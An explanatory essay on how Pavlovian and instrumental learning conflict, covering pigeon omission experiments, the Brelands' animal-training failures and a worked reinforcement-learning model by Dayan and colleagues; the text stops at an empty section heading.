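# Pavlovian versus instrumental control: how one learned value can produce conflicting behaviour

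## What are Pavlovian and instrumental control?

Pavlovian and instrumental control are two ways in which learning about rewards and punishments governs behaviour. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams published an experiment that put the two in conflict. A key on the wall of a pigeon's chamber lit up for six seconds, and grain followed only if the pigeon did not peck the key. Most pigeons kept pecking it anyway over repeated trials.

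Food cannot be rewarding these pecks, since a peck never brings any. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) proposes that the bird learns from the same grain both how much reward each action brings and how much reward to expect when the key lights up. In this account, learning about the actions favours holding back, but the expectation of reward triggers pecking directly.

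### Procedure and controller

The words "Pavlovian" and "instrumental" each have two meanings, which psychologists have often confused. As names for procedures, they describe what an experimenter arranges. In a Pavlovian procedure, the reward or punishment arrives whatever the animal does. Ivan Pavlov's dogs heard a metronome and then got food, and after some repetitions they salivated at the sound. In an instrumental procedure, which many psychologists call "operant", the outcome depends on the animal's response. Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes, and a cat could get out and reach a piece of food only by working the latch. An observer can tell which procedure is in use from how the apparatus works, without watching the animal.

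Pavlovian and instrumental control are two processes inside an animal that can produce a given movement. Under instrumental control, the animal selects actions based on the consequences they have had or that it expects them to have. Under Pavlovian control, a cue (a stimulus that has come to predict reward or punishment) triggers a fixed response, whatever that response brings about. *Reframing dopamine* (2023) lists the usual responses as approach and engagement for cues that predict reward, and withdrawal and inhibition for cues that predict punishment.

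"Fixed" here means that consequences do not shape the response, but its form can still vary with the reward the cue predicts. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, describe an experiment in which a lever slid into rats' cages shortly before a reward. The rats licked and gnawed the lever when the reward was food, but sniffed and pawed it when the reward was pleasurable brain stimulation.

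B. F. Skinner, who founded the study of operant behaviour, thought that the two procedures produced separate kinds of learning and that the Pavlovian kind mostly concerned glands and smooth muscle. Lewon and Domjan dispute both claims. Skinner's school used pecking, a skeletal movement, as a model instrumental response, but pigeons also come to peck a key that merely lights up before food arrives. An experimenter therefore cannot tell which controller produced a movement by looking at it, and has to change what the movement brings about and see whether the behaviour changes too.

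Most situations engage both controllers, so knowing the procedure does not settle the question either. Suppose a light signals to a rat that pressing a lever will now produce a food pellet. The rat can learn that pressing brings the pellet. But Watson, de Wit and colleagues (2012) point out in *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* that every rewarded trial also pairs the light with the pellet. Pavlovian learning needs only such pairings.

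Lewon and Domjan think this overlap is probably impossible to remove. An experimenter can ensure that reward never follows a Pavlovian response by cancelling the food whenever the response occurs. But there is no equivalent way to remove the cues from an instrumental task, because an animal always acts somewhere and in the presence of something. Some researchers tried to come close by having rats push the same rod left or right, but the two pushes still exposed the rats to different spatial cues.

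This argument shows that Pavlovian learning can take place in any instrumental task, but not how much it contributes to behaviour there. The older evidence on that question is mixed. In animals working for food, conditioned salivation sometimes came before the instrumental response, sometimes with it and sometimes after it. If the process behind the salivation were driving the action, we would expect the salivation to come first. However, salivation may have been the wrong Pavlovian response to measure.

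In everyday life the overlap rarely does harm. Food tends to be near the signs of food, so an animal that approaches the signs usually eats. The two kinds of control conflict when a task demands the opposite of the Pavlovian response. One example is the pigeon's task, an omission schedule, in which the animal must hold back in front of a cue for reward. Another is active avoidance, in which an animal must act quickly to escape a punishment although the warning cue tends to make it freeze.

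### Values and prediction errors

To explain how the two controllers could learn from the same rewards and still disagree, we need a few quantities from reinforcement learning. This is the mathematical theory of how an agent can improve its behaviour from reward alone. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives the standard definitions.

The state value, v, is the reward an agent can expect in a situation, averaged over the actions it takes there. If rewards can also come later, v includes them, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The action value, Q, is the reward the agent can expect from taking a particular action in that situation. The state value is the average of these action values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. An action's advantage, Q − v, is how much better or worse it is than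 what the agent gets on average there.

A pigeon on the omission schedule might peck on one trial in four. Not pecking always brings grain and pecking never does, so their action values are 1 and 0. The pigeon gets grain on three trials in four, so the state value is 0.75. Subtracting this from each action value gives an advantage of +0.25 for not pecking and −0.75 for pecking.

An animal has to estimate these numbers from experience. In the standard account it does so by means of the prediction error, the difference between the reward it receives and the reward it expected. After each trial the estimate moves a fraction of the way towards what happened:

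new v = v + η(r − v)

Here r is the reward and η is the learning rate, the fraction of the prediction error that is added to v. Suppose a key light has never predicted anything, so v = 0, and η = 0.2. The light comes on and grain follows, which counts as a reward of 1. The prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1, and a fifth of it is added to v, which becomes 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8 and v rises to 0.36. After ten rewarded trials v is about 0.89. If the grain then fails to come, the error is about −0.89 and v drops to about 0.71.

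Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule of this kind for Pavlovian conditioning in 1972, mainly to explain why pairing a stimulus with an outcome is not always enough for learning. If a rabbit already expects a puff of air to the eye after a tone, it learns almost nothing about a light that the experimenter later adds to the tone. The rabbit already predicts the puff from the tone, so there is no prediction error to drive learning about the light.

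Action values change by the same rule, but the agent can update Q only for the action it took, because it does not find out what outcome the other action would have produced. It updates the state value on every trial, whichever action it took.

When several steps separate a cue from its reward, the error must also take in what the agent has come to expect in the meantime. The temporal-difference error does this:

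error = r + γ × v(next situation) − v(present situation)

Reaching a high-value situation acts much like a reward, so value spreads backwards from the food to the cue, and then to whatever reliably precedes the cue. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a pattern that resembles the reward prediction error. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) describes and partly disputes a leading view that conditioned responding simply reflects the value these errors have built up, and that dopamine affects the response only through learning.

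### From values to choices

An agent that always took the action with the higher estimate might never discover that it had underestimated the other. Many models of choice therefore use the softmax rule, under which the better action is more likely but not certain. The rule turns each action value into a positive score by means of the exponential function, and an action's probability is its share of the total. For two actions a and b:

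p(a) = exp(μQ(a)) / (exp(μQ(a)) + exp(μQ(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ(Q(a) − Q(b))))

The number μ sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher value. At μ = 0, it chooses at random. If action a is worth 1 and action b is worth 0, the agent picks a about 73% of the time at μ = 1 and more than 99% of the time at μ = 5.

The last expression depends only on the difference between the two action values. Subtracting v from both leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is why Dayan and colleagues can work with advantages instead. For the same reason, the state value has no effect on which action a purely instrumental learner chooses. Such a learner would do well on the omission schedule. Its action value for holding back would rise towards 1, its action value for pecking would stay at 0, and with μ = 5 it would end up pecking on fewer than one trial in a hundred.

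Real pigeons do worse because, on this account, the state value also directly affects their behaviour. Instrumental control compares the values of the actions to find out which one brings reward, while a Pavlovian response is a fixed reaction to the value of the situation. *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases* (2010) describes the Pavlovian controller as a system that learns the values of states and links them to inborn behaviours such as approach and withdrawal. It never compares the outcomes of approaching and staying away.

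The more often the pigeon holds back from pecking, the more often grain follows the light. This raises v, which strengthens the urge to peck. Dayan and colleagues model this by adding a share of v to the tendency to peck and nothing to the tendency to hold back.

An inborn reaction like this is less useful in the pigeon's chamber than it has been over the history of the species. Approaching signs of food has presumably led to food often enough that animals born with the tendency do better than those that must learn it by trial and error. The tendency can even speed up instrumental training, because a pigeon can learn to peck a key for grain sooner if the key already attracts pecks.

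### Working to produce a cue

The two controllers work together even more closely in conditioned reinforcement. An experimenter first pairs a light with food. Later, when the food is gone, rats learn to press a lever that only turns on the light. The experimenter compares this with pressing on a second lever, which does nothing in the version that *The amygdala* (2013) defines. In *Preconditioned cues have no value* (2017), each of two levers produced a cue for two seconds, and the rats pressed more for the cue that had been paired with reward than for the one that had not.

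The temporal-difference error explains how pressing can be reinforced without food. Suppose the light has a value of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the action value of pressing starts at 0. The first press brings no food but turns on the light, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.2, the action value of pressing rises to 0.18. The effect should wear off in time, because the light loses value each time it comes on without food.

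The experimenters also tested the same rats with a cue that they had presented before the to-be-rewarded cue, at a stage when no cue had yet been paired with reward. By the arithmetic above, this earlier cue should have gained no value, because there was none yet to pass back. The rats indeed pressed no more for it than for its control, even though they could in principle have linked it to the reward in two steps.

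Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, concludes that a cue for food is both a means to food and valuable in itself. The paper cites an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a visual cue predicted sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water unappealing by giving it with lithium chloride, which causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever for the cue, so at least part of its value no longer depended on the food. Another part apparently still did, because animals in a study by Rescorla stopped responding to a food cue once the food had lost its value. Cues for punishment have the opposite effect, so rats avoid pressing a lever that produces a cue they associate with shock.

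Dayan and colleagues use conditioned reinforcement to interpret the cases of conflict. Animals will work to turn on a light that predicts food, so instrumental control must attach value to the light, just as Pavlovian control does. But instrumental control produces the presses that turn the light on, while Pavlovian control produces the approach to the light once it is on. When the light is beside the food tray, approaching it brings the animal closer to the food.

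Instrumental control takes two forms. Under goal-directed control, an animal uses its knowledge of how the world works to predict what an action will lead to, while under habitual control it relies on stored values or tendencies left by past rewards. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets. If an experimenter lets it eat its fill of pellets and then returns it to the lever without giving it any more, goal-directed pressing drops at once, whereas habitual pressing continues.

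## Do animals keep making responses that cost them food?

Many pigeons keep pecking a lit key even when pecking loses them food, and experimenters have reported similar behaviour in dogs, rats and rabbits. The experimenters disagree about how much food the animals lose and why some birds stop pecking while others continue. The Williamses' experiment followed a discovery that two other psychologists had published a year earlier about how pigeons start pecking a lit key.

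### Autoshaping

In the 1960s, experimenters usually taught a pigeon to peck a key by shaping, which means rewarding movements that come closer and closer to a peck. Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins wanted to know whether they could skip this stage. They lit the key and then gave the bird grain, whatever it had done. Of their 70 pigeons, as Lewon and Domjan recount, 68 pecked the key during two sessions of 80 trials each. Most first pecked it between trials 20 and 40. Brown and Jenkins called the effect autoshaping.

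Accidental reward cannot explain a bird's first peck, because grain cannot reward a peck that the bird has not yet made. It might explain later pecks, since a bird that happened to peck just before the grain arrived would have had the same experience as one that earned its grain by pecking. Brown and Jenkins therefore looked at when the first peck came. It came sooner when the light preceded the grain than when the grain preceded the light or the two came at unrelated times.

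Accidental reward could still explain all the later pecks. An omission schedule rules it out, because grain never follows a peck. Fred Sheffield had devised the method to study salivation in dogs, withholding food on any trial in which the dog salivated at the signal for food. His dogs came to salivate anyway, and one of them, Vicki, kept doing so over 800 trials. Psychologists already regarded salivation as Pavlovian, so pecking, the model instrumental response of Skinner's school, was a harder test.

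### Four experiments with pigeons

In the Williamses' chamber, a peck at the lit key immediately turned off the light and cancelled the grain. Ten of the pigeons faced this rule from the first time the light came on, so grain had never followed their pecks. Lewon and Domjan report that all ten still began to peck, and nine kept doing so. Other birds were first given a period when pecks brought grain. When pecks began to cancel the grain instead, these birds pecked slightly less but continued for more than 1,000 trials.

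Psychologists now call this procedure negative automaintenance. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, point out one exception, pigeon P19, which was the only bird in this first experiment to collect more than 90% of the grain on offer.

The Williamses' second experiment tested whether a lit key attracts pecks even when it has nothing to do with food. The birds kept pecking only if the light came with at least some grain.

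The third experiment tested whether the birds could learn what their pecks did. The Williamses added a second key that lit up and went dark with the first. Pecking the first key still cancelled the grain, but pecking the second had no effect. The pigeons pecked mainly at the harmless key, and so collected more grain. When the experimenters swapped the keys' roles without any signal, the birds soon switched to the newly harmless key. So although the birds could not learn to stop pecking, they could apparently learn from the consequences where to peck.

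Both keys were lit before the same deliveries of grain, so the pairing of light with grain cannot by itself explain the birds' preference. But the birds may not need to know much about the consequences of pecking either. In the simulation by Lesaint and colleagues, a simulated bird attends to one key at a time and learns a separate value for each. The harmless key ends up with the higher value because grain always comes after the bird pecks it.

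In the fourth experiment, the Williamses added a key that stayed lit even between trials. Pecking it had no effect. After each trial the lit key changed position on the panel (left, middle or right), so a change of position still signalled that grain might soon come. When this was the only key available, most of the birds pecked it. When the key that lost them grain was also available, they pecked that one and ignored the continuously lit key. Only a harmless key that also lit up just before grain was due could draw them away from the key that lost them grain.

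The pigeons pecked the keys that best predicted when grain was coming, which supports the Pavlovian explanation. If they had merely needed something to peck, the continuous key would have served as well as any other, without losing them any grain.

Chicks peck at a signal for food even if pecking has never brought them food. This matters because a pigeon has eaten grain by pecking all its life, and might peck the key out of the same habit. To rule out such a history, Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks food and water from hatching, including as rewards in the omission experiment, so the chicks never approached or touched either themselves. The chicks still made feeding movements at a lit key that came before food and drinking movements at one that came before water. They did not respond in this way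 to a key that came before sand, or to one whose light was unrelated to food or water.

### Do the birds register the cost?

Pigeons usually peck less under an omission rule than in ordinary autoshaping, but this difference does not by itself show that they have learned that pecking prevents grain. Every peck under omission produces a trial on which the light comes without grain, so the light becomes a poorer predictor of grain. This alone should weaken a Pavlovian response, even in a bird that learned nothing about the consequences of pecking.

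Schwartz and Williams avoided this problem in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*. They gave each of eight pigeons two kinds of trial. A peck cancelled the grain when the key was red but had no effect when it was white, and the experimenters matched the frequency of grain on white trials to what the same bird had obtained on red trials. A bird that refrained from pecking often enough to get grain on 60% of its red trials would therefore also get grain on 60% of its white trials, however much it pecked. The two colours would predict grain equally well, and only the effect of a peck would differ.

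All eight birds pecked substantially more at the white key than at the red one. On occasional trials with both keys lit, they preferred the white key, and when the experimenters exchanged the colours, the birds' behaviour shifted too. Pigeons are therefore sensitive to losing food by pecking, but not enough to stop. This result is hard to explain with either a purely Pavlovian or a purely instrumental account. If pecking were purely Pavlovian, equally good predictors of grain should attract equally many pecks, and a purely instrumental account has trouble explaining the pecks at the red key because they were never rewarded.

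The pecks may come in two kinds. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, measured how long the beak stayed on the key. Under an omission rule, nearly all the pecks lasted less than 20 milliseconds. Pecks that earned grain generally lasted two to five times as long, whether the bird had to make a set number of pecks or grain became available only after a set time. A pigeon's first pecks were short under every procedure.

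Schwartz and Williams then rewarded the two kinds of peck differently. Only the number of long pecks changed with the reward. They proposed that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding and that food increases them directly, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences. An ordinary key records both as the same response. If Schwartz and Williams are right, part of the conflict between Pavlovian and instrumental control is visible in how long the pecks last.

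If consequences do not affect short pecks, and nearly all pecks under an omission rule are short, it is unclear why the eight birds pecked the red key less than the white one. The additional pecks at the white key may have been mostly long, and the grain that often followed them by coincidence could have rewarded them. Alternatively, consequences may affect short pecks more than Schwartz and Williams supposed.

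### How much grain do pigeons really lose?

Some later experimenters found less pecking than the Williamses had. In one experiment, a key lit up for six seconds about twice a minute, and pecks turned off the light and cancelled the grain. Seven of the twelve pigeons never developed the habit of pecking the key, and the experimenters offered an instrumental explanation for the five that did.

In their explanation, when the bird doesn't peck, the light goes off just as the grain arrives. The pigeon could therefore come to find the light going off rewarding, in the same way that rats come to work for a light that has preceded food. Because a peck also turns the light off, pecking would give the bird a small, immediate reward but make it lose the grain. Such pecking would be instrumental behaviour with a poor result, without any involvement of the Pavlovian controller.

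To test the idea, the experimenters changed the procedure for four of the five birds so that a peck no longer turned off the light immediately. Three of the four stopped pecking. For the fifth bird, they changed the trials without a peck so that the grain no longer arrived when the light ended, and this bird also stopped pecking.

Schwartz tested the same explanation in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking* and came to the opposite conclusion. Pecks cancelled the grain but did not turn off the key light, which went off only at the end of the period when grain could be available. Pecking therefore could not produce the supposed reward of a darkened key, and the light going off no longer signalled grain. The pigeons still pecked on 50% to 66% of trials, losing at least half their grain.

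The strongest evidence against persistent pecking came from Sanabria and colleagues, in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006). They trained twelve pigeons in one of three ways before introducing the omission rule. Some birds had 14 to 16 sessions in which the light simply preceded grain, others had 168 to 237 such sessions, and a third group earned grain by pecking for 4 to 10 sessions. All the birds then spent 17 to 27 sessions under omission. Pecking almost disappeared in every group, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute, close to the rate expected from birds that peck a key occasionally for no particular reason.

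Whether pecks turn off the light cannot by itself explain such different results. The key stayed lit after a peck in both Schwartz's procedure and Sanabria and colleagues', but Schwartz's pigeons pecked on most trials, while Sanabria and colleagues' pigeons hardly pecked at all.

Training history does not look like a good explanation either. Sanabria and colleagues' birds stopped pecking after both long and short training, although hundreds of sessions in which grain followed the light whether or not the bird pecked might be expected to make stopping harder. All of these birds had experience with the key, while most of the Williamses' birds had none. But the Williamses' experienced birds kept pecking too, so experience alone cannot be what makes pigeons stop.

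The experimenters also measured pecking in different ways. In the 1969 experiments, the first peck at the key cancelled the grain and turned off the light, so a bird could peck that key at most once per trial. If the key stays lit, a bird can peck it many times, and the peck rate can make omission look more effective than it is. A pigeon that goes from ten pecks per trial to one has reduced its rate by 90% but still loses the grain every time.

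But this is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Suppose the 1.3 pecks a minute refer to time with the key lit, and the light lasted six seconds, as it did in 1969. A minute of light is then ten trials, so the birds pecked on at most about one trial in eight, still far fewer than the one in two or more that Schwartz found.

The remaining possible explanation is that the birds themselves differed. All these experiments used small groups, and birds varied widely even within a group, as P19 and the seven pigeons that never took up pecking show. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the Williamses' birds were mostly sign-trackers, which approach the cue itself, while those of Sanabria and colleagues were mostly goal-trackers, which approach the place where the food will arrive. A goal-tracker loses no food under an omission rule, so it could seem to have overcome a Pavlovian response when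 it was only making a different one. Their simulation reproduces both patterns, but they chose its settings by hand to do so. It shows that the explanation could work, but testing it would require classifying real birds beforehand.

My reading of the dispute would be too neat if it ended in a typical figure for the grain that pigeons lose.

Under an omission rule, in which a peck cancels the food, birds pecked on anywhere from almost no trials to more than half, depending on the experiment. The experiments agree that the rule reduces pecking, but several found birds that kept pecking and lost a substantial amount of food. A theory of the conflict therefore has to explain both the birds that stop and those that continue.

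### What remains when the pecking stops

A key or lever registers only contact or pressure, so an animal can stop making the counted response and still be drawn to the cue. Eldridge and colleagues recorded pigeons' movements under an omission rule in 1987 and found that the birds pecked the key less but kept approaching it and making pecking motions.

Rats can also acquire a response that only ever loses them food. Lewon and Domjan cite an experiment by Atnip in which rats came to press a lever under an omission rule. In *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible cue-directed motivation*, Townsend, Amaya and colleagues (2023) used a stock of rats in which nearly every animal becomes a sign-tracker, and filmed what they do at the lever once pressing it loses them food.

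In each of twelve training sessions, one lever slid into the cage 25 times, for ten seconds each time, and a food pellet followed regardless of what the rat did. A second lever also appeared 25 times, but nothing followed it. The rats learned to bite and grab the lever that predicted food. The experimenters then ran seven sessions under an omission rule, in which any movement of that lever cancelled the pellet.

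The rats soon moved the lever less. The experimenters also scored videos, noting what each rat was doing at five moments in each of six trials per selected session. Among the rats that received no active drug, biting and grabbing became less common, while sniffing and light touches that did not move the lever became more common. These rats were still interested in the lever, although records from its switch alone might have led the experimenters to conclude that the attraction was fading.

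The experiment mainly examined the role of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region involved in motivation. Before each of the first five omission sessions, the experimenters infused some rats with a drug that blocks one of the two main types of acetylcholine receptor, nicotinic or muscarinic. Rats with blocked nicotinic receptors at first kept pressing the lever for longer, but later turned more to the food tray. Rats with blocked muscarinic receptors stopped biting and grabbing the lever sooner, and sniffed and looked at it more. The nicotinic blocker had no significant effect on pressing in another group, which continued to receive pellets regardless of what the rats did. This drug therefore seems to have affected how the rats adapted to the new rule more than how strongly the lever attracted them.

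The remaining sniffing may not be purely Pavlovian. A rat that sniffs the lever without moving it gets its pellet shortly afterwards, so the pellet may reward the sniffing. The omission schedule was meant to exclude this kind of accidental reward, but it does so only for the response it punishes. Sniffing also doesn't lose the rat any food. The videos therefore show that a cue can still attract an animal after it has changed its behaviour to protect its food, but they don't show that animals will keep sacrificing food to reach a cue.

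### Animals that would not let go

Eight years before the Williamses' paper, the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described a series of failures that look much like the pigeons' behaviour. They used Skinner's methods to train animals for zoos, shop displays and television, and had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) plays on the title of Skinner's first book, *The Behavior of Organisms*.

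The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to put coins into a metal box for food. It quickly learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It would rub the coin against the inside of the box, pull it out again and clutch it for several seconds. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought no food and got worse over time, and the Brelands had to abandon the display.

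Pigs learned a similar task, carrying large wooden coins to a piggy bank, and at first did it eagerly. After weeks or months, they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to carry four coins roughly six feet, and no longer earned enough food for the day. The Brelands suspected that it was not hungry enough, but making it hungrier strengthened the behaviour, even though a hungrier animal had more reason to deliver the coins quickly.

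In another display, chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide. About a fifth of them failed because they seized the capsules, dragged them into the cage and pounded them on the floor, which earned them nothing. They almost never did this while the capsules lay still in training, but started once the capsules came rolling towards them.

The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". In their view, learned behaviour gradually gives way to the species' inborn ways of getting food: raccoons wash their prey, pigs root, and chickens break open seed pods and kill insects. This explains the form of the behaviour better than its timing, because it doesn't show why an animal that has handled coins properly for weeks should begin to treat them as food. Pavlovian learning may explain the timing, since the coin repeatedly comes before food, and the more reliably it does so, the more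 it should attract the responses that belong to food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) made this connection early on, treating instinctive drift, autoshaping and the persistence of autoshaped pecking as related anomalies. They compared learning to natural selection. In their account, some principles generate behaviour before any reward has acted on it, and reward then eliminates some of that behaviour.

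The Brelands' stories are weaker evidence than the pigeon experiments. The Brelands picked their examples from many failures and had no comparison animals, such as pigs that handled coins without getting food. The pigs were also eventually fed after rooting, so food might have rewarded the rooting to some extent. The chickens with the capsules are better evidence, because those that dragged a capsule into the cage got no reward.

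### Chasing food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built a runway in which young chicks could reach their food only by walking away from it. The food cup moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as far. If the cup was 20 cm ahead and the chick walked 10 cm towards it, the cup moved 20 cm further off and the gap grew to 30 cm. If the chick instead walked 10 cm away, the cup followed by 20 cm and the gap shrank to 10 cm. For a control group, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so these chicks could catch it by walking towards it for longer than usual.

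Forty chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. For half the chicks in each condition, only the cup moved, and for the others, the whole visible surroundings moved with it. The control chicks succeeded on 99% of trials when only the cup moved and 94% when the surroundings moved too. The chicks that had to walk away from the cup succeeded on only 35% and 22%. Some of these chicks ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell, so they didn't fail because they were too weak or too slow. When Hershberger switched the device off, they reached the cup on nearly every trial.

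Watson and colleagues interpret the chicks' approach as Pavlovian. The cup had come to predict food and so triggered approach, whereas a chick under instrumental control should have learned to run the other way. Hershberger instead explained it by feedback. On this view, a chick chooses what it wants to see, in this case the cup getting closer, rather than its leg movements. Its legs automatically work to reduce the difference between that and what it sees. The runway reversed the effect of walking, so each correction increased the difference.

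Both explanations treat approach as automatic, and the experiment does not clearly separate them. A further experiment could do so by having chicks walk towards an object they had no reason to associate with food. The Pavlovian account gives no reason to expect special difficulty with this, but the feedback account predicts that the chicks would chase that object away too.

Where only the cup moved, a piece of glitter tape on the wall marked where chick and cup would meet. The chicks first learned to walk to the tape and then turn round to eat. As they got better at this, they began to turn towards the cup too soon and chased it away again. Their success rate rose for some days and then fell. In the harder condition, where everything moved, one chick learned to sidestep along the runway with its head up, facing the wall, until the tape above the cup was directly in front of it. It succeeded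 on 54 of its last 60 trials, but if it lowered its head at the wrong moment and saw the cup, it chased the cup like the others.

Wolfgang Köhler describes a similar difficulty in *The Mentality of Apes*. Hens kept rushing at a wire fence with food behind it, even when they knew most of the way round. Some found the detour when he shortened it, but others kept running up against the wire even in the simplest arrangements.

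Köhler also tested a dog that had no trouble with detours. She ran round a fence at once when he threw food well beyond it, but when he dropped the food just on the other side, she stayed where she was, pushing her nose against the wire. This was one dog on one occasion, and the sight and smell of the food itself kept her there, without any need for a learned cue. But she had just taken the same route round the same fence, so she is very unlikely to have failed because she didn't know the way.

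## How can one learned value pull behaviour two ways?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a simulated pigeon on the omission schedule learns to leave the lit key alone. Dayan and colleagues' 2006 model adds one term, which makes the grain that the bird earns by holding back also strengthen its tendency to peck. If the term has enough weight, the bird keeps losing food indefinitely.

### Why ordinary learning cannot produce the effect

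On each trial the simulated bird either withholds its peck and gets grain (r = 1) or pecks and gets nothing (r = 0). It learns three numbers, which all start at 0: the state value v, the action value qN of withholding ("no-go"), and the action value qG of pecking ("go").

The prediction-error rule updates v after every trial, qN only after withholding, and qG only after pecking. Pecking never brings grain, so qG stays at 0, while qN rises towards 1.

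The bird then chooses by the softmax rule, applied to the advantages qN − v and qG − v. Both contain the same −v, so it cancels out:

p(withhold) = σ(μ(qN − qG))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) converts any number x into a probability, which is one half at x = 0, higher for positive x and lower for negative x. Once qN reaches 1, the bird withholds with probability σ(μ), about 0.95 for μ = 3 and 0.993 for μ = 5.

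A lower μ would make the bird choose more randomly and so peck more often, but σ(μ) never drops below one half. A learner of this kind therefore cannot end up pecking on most trials, although some of Schwartz's pigeons did.

### Adding the Pavlovian term

Dayan and colleagues change this by labelling one of the two actions, pecking, as the Pavlovian response. They give the instrumental advantages a weight of 1 − ω, and they add ω times the state value to the tendency to peck:

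tendency to withhold = (1 − ω)(qN − v)

tendency to peck = (1 − ω)(qG − v) + ωv

When these go into the softmax rule, the copies of v inside the brackets cancel as before, but the last one has no counterpart on the other side and stays:

p(withhold) = σ(μ((1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv))

Every delivery of grain now has two opposite effects. It raises qN, which favours withholding, and it raises v, which favours pecking.

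The paper shows learning curves for two weights, ω = 0.2 and ω = 0.8, with μ = 5. It doesn't go through single trials, but the first few are easy to calculate from its equations. The paper's text gives the learning rate as 0.1, but the figure caption gives 0.2, which the calculations here use. The choice affects how fast the bird learns and how much its behaviour fluctuates, but not the equilibrium.

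At the start every value is 0, so the bird withholds with probability 0.5. If it pecks, it gets nothing, which is what it expected, and no value changes. Suppose that it withholds. The grain raises both qN and v to 0.2. For a bird with ω = 0.8, the expression inside σ becomes

5 × (0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2) = −0.6

and the probability of withholding drops to about 0.35. For a bird with ω = 0.2, the two weights change places, the result is +0.6, and the probability rises to about 0.65. The same piece of grain has made one bird more likely to earn the next piece and the other bird less likely.

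If the bird with ω = 0.8 withholds again, v and qN both rise to 0.36, and its probability of withholding falls further, to about 0.25. If it pecks instead, v drops to 0.16 while qN stays at 0.2, and the probability recovers to about 0.39. Getting grain raises v, and a higher v makes pecking more likely. When the bird pecks, it gets no grain, so v falls again. *Reframing dopamine* describes this loop as slow negative feedback and notes that it could make behaviour oscillate.

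The bird learns what its pecks do despite the loop. Pecking does not change qN, so qN climbs towards 1 however often the bird pecks. The simulated pigeon still pecks in the long run, even though it values the two actions correctly by then.

### Where the loop settles

Once qN is close to 1 and qG is 0, only v still moves. The bird receives a reward of 1 whenever it withholds and 0 whenever it pecks, so its average reward equals its probability of withholding. If behaviour settles down, v must therefore equal p, and the choice rule becomes an equation in p alone:

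p = σ(μ(1 − ω − ωp))

As p goes from 0 to 1, the left side rises and the right side falls (or stays level if ω = 0), so the two sides are equal at exactly one value of p. For μ = 5 and ω = 0.8, that value is about 0.38, so the bird loses its grain on about 62% of trials. For μ = 5 and ω = 0.2, p is about 0.95.

At ω = 2/3, the expression in brackets is 1/3 − 2p/3, which is zero when p = 1/2. Since σ(0) is also 1/2, the equation holds for any μ, because μ is multiplied by zero. A bird with this weight therefore pecks on half the trials, however strongly it favours the better option.

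Dayan and colleagues plot the equilibrium for a range of weights. Solving the equation for a few cases, which they do not list, gives these probabilities of withholding:

| Pavlovian weight ω | μ = 1 | μ = 5 | μ = 20 | μ without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
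| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0 |

The last column also goes beyond the paper. When μ is very large, the bird follows the stronger tendency, even if the difference is slight. If ω is less than 1/2, then 1 − ω − ωp is positive even at p = 1, so the bird always withholds and loses no food. If ω is 1/2, the loss still shrinks to zero as μ grows, but slowly. If ω is greater than 1/2, the tendency to peck is stronger whenever the bird has recently been collecting most of its grain. The bird then loses some food, because p settles at (1 − ω)/ω, where the two tendencies are equal.

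Choosing less randomly therefore helps some birds and harms others. Above ω = 2/3, a higher μ makes the bird do worse, because the stronger tendency is more often the wrong one. More experience doesn't help either, because qN cannot exceed the size of the reward. A learner whose preferences could grow without limit, however, might overcome the term.

The equation also gives rough estimates of ω for real pigeons. If μ = 5, pecking on 50% to 66% of trials, as Schwartz's birds did, corresponds to ω between about 0.67 and 0.85. Collecting 90% of the grain, roughly what pigeon P19 achieved, corresponds to ω of about 0.3. But nobody has measured μ for these birds, and different combinations of ω and μ can produce the same behaviour. A bird that pecks on 31% of trials could have ω = 0.5 and μ = 5, or ω = 0.2 and μ of about 1.2. Within this model, however, a bird that pecks on more than half the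 trials must have ω above 2/3, whatever its μ.

A better test might be to compare how often the bird withholds after each outcome. With ω = 0.8, μ = 5 and a learning rate of 0.2, a bird at equilibrium should withhold on about 27% of trials that follow grain, but on about 45% of trials that follow a peck. An instrumental learner should show no such pattern once it has learned the task, and while it is learning, it should withhold more after being rewarded for withholding.

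### What the weight does

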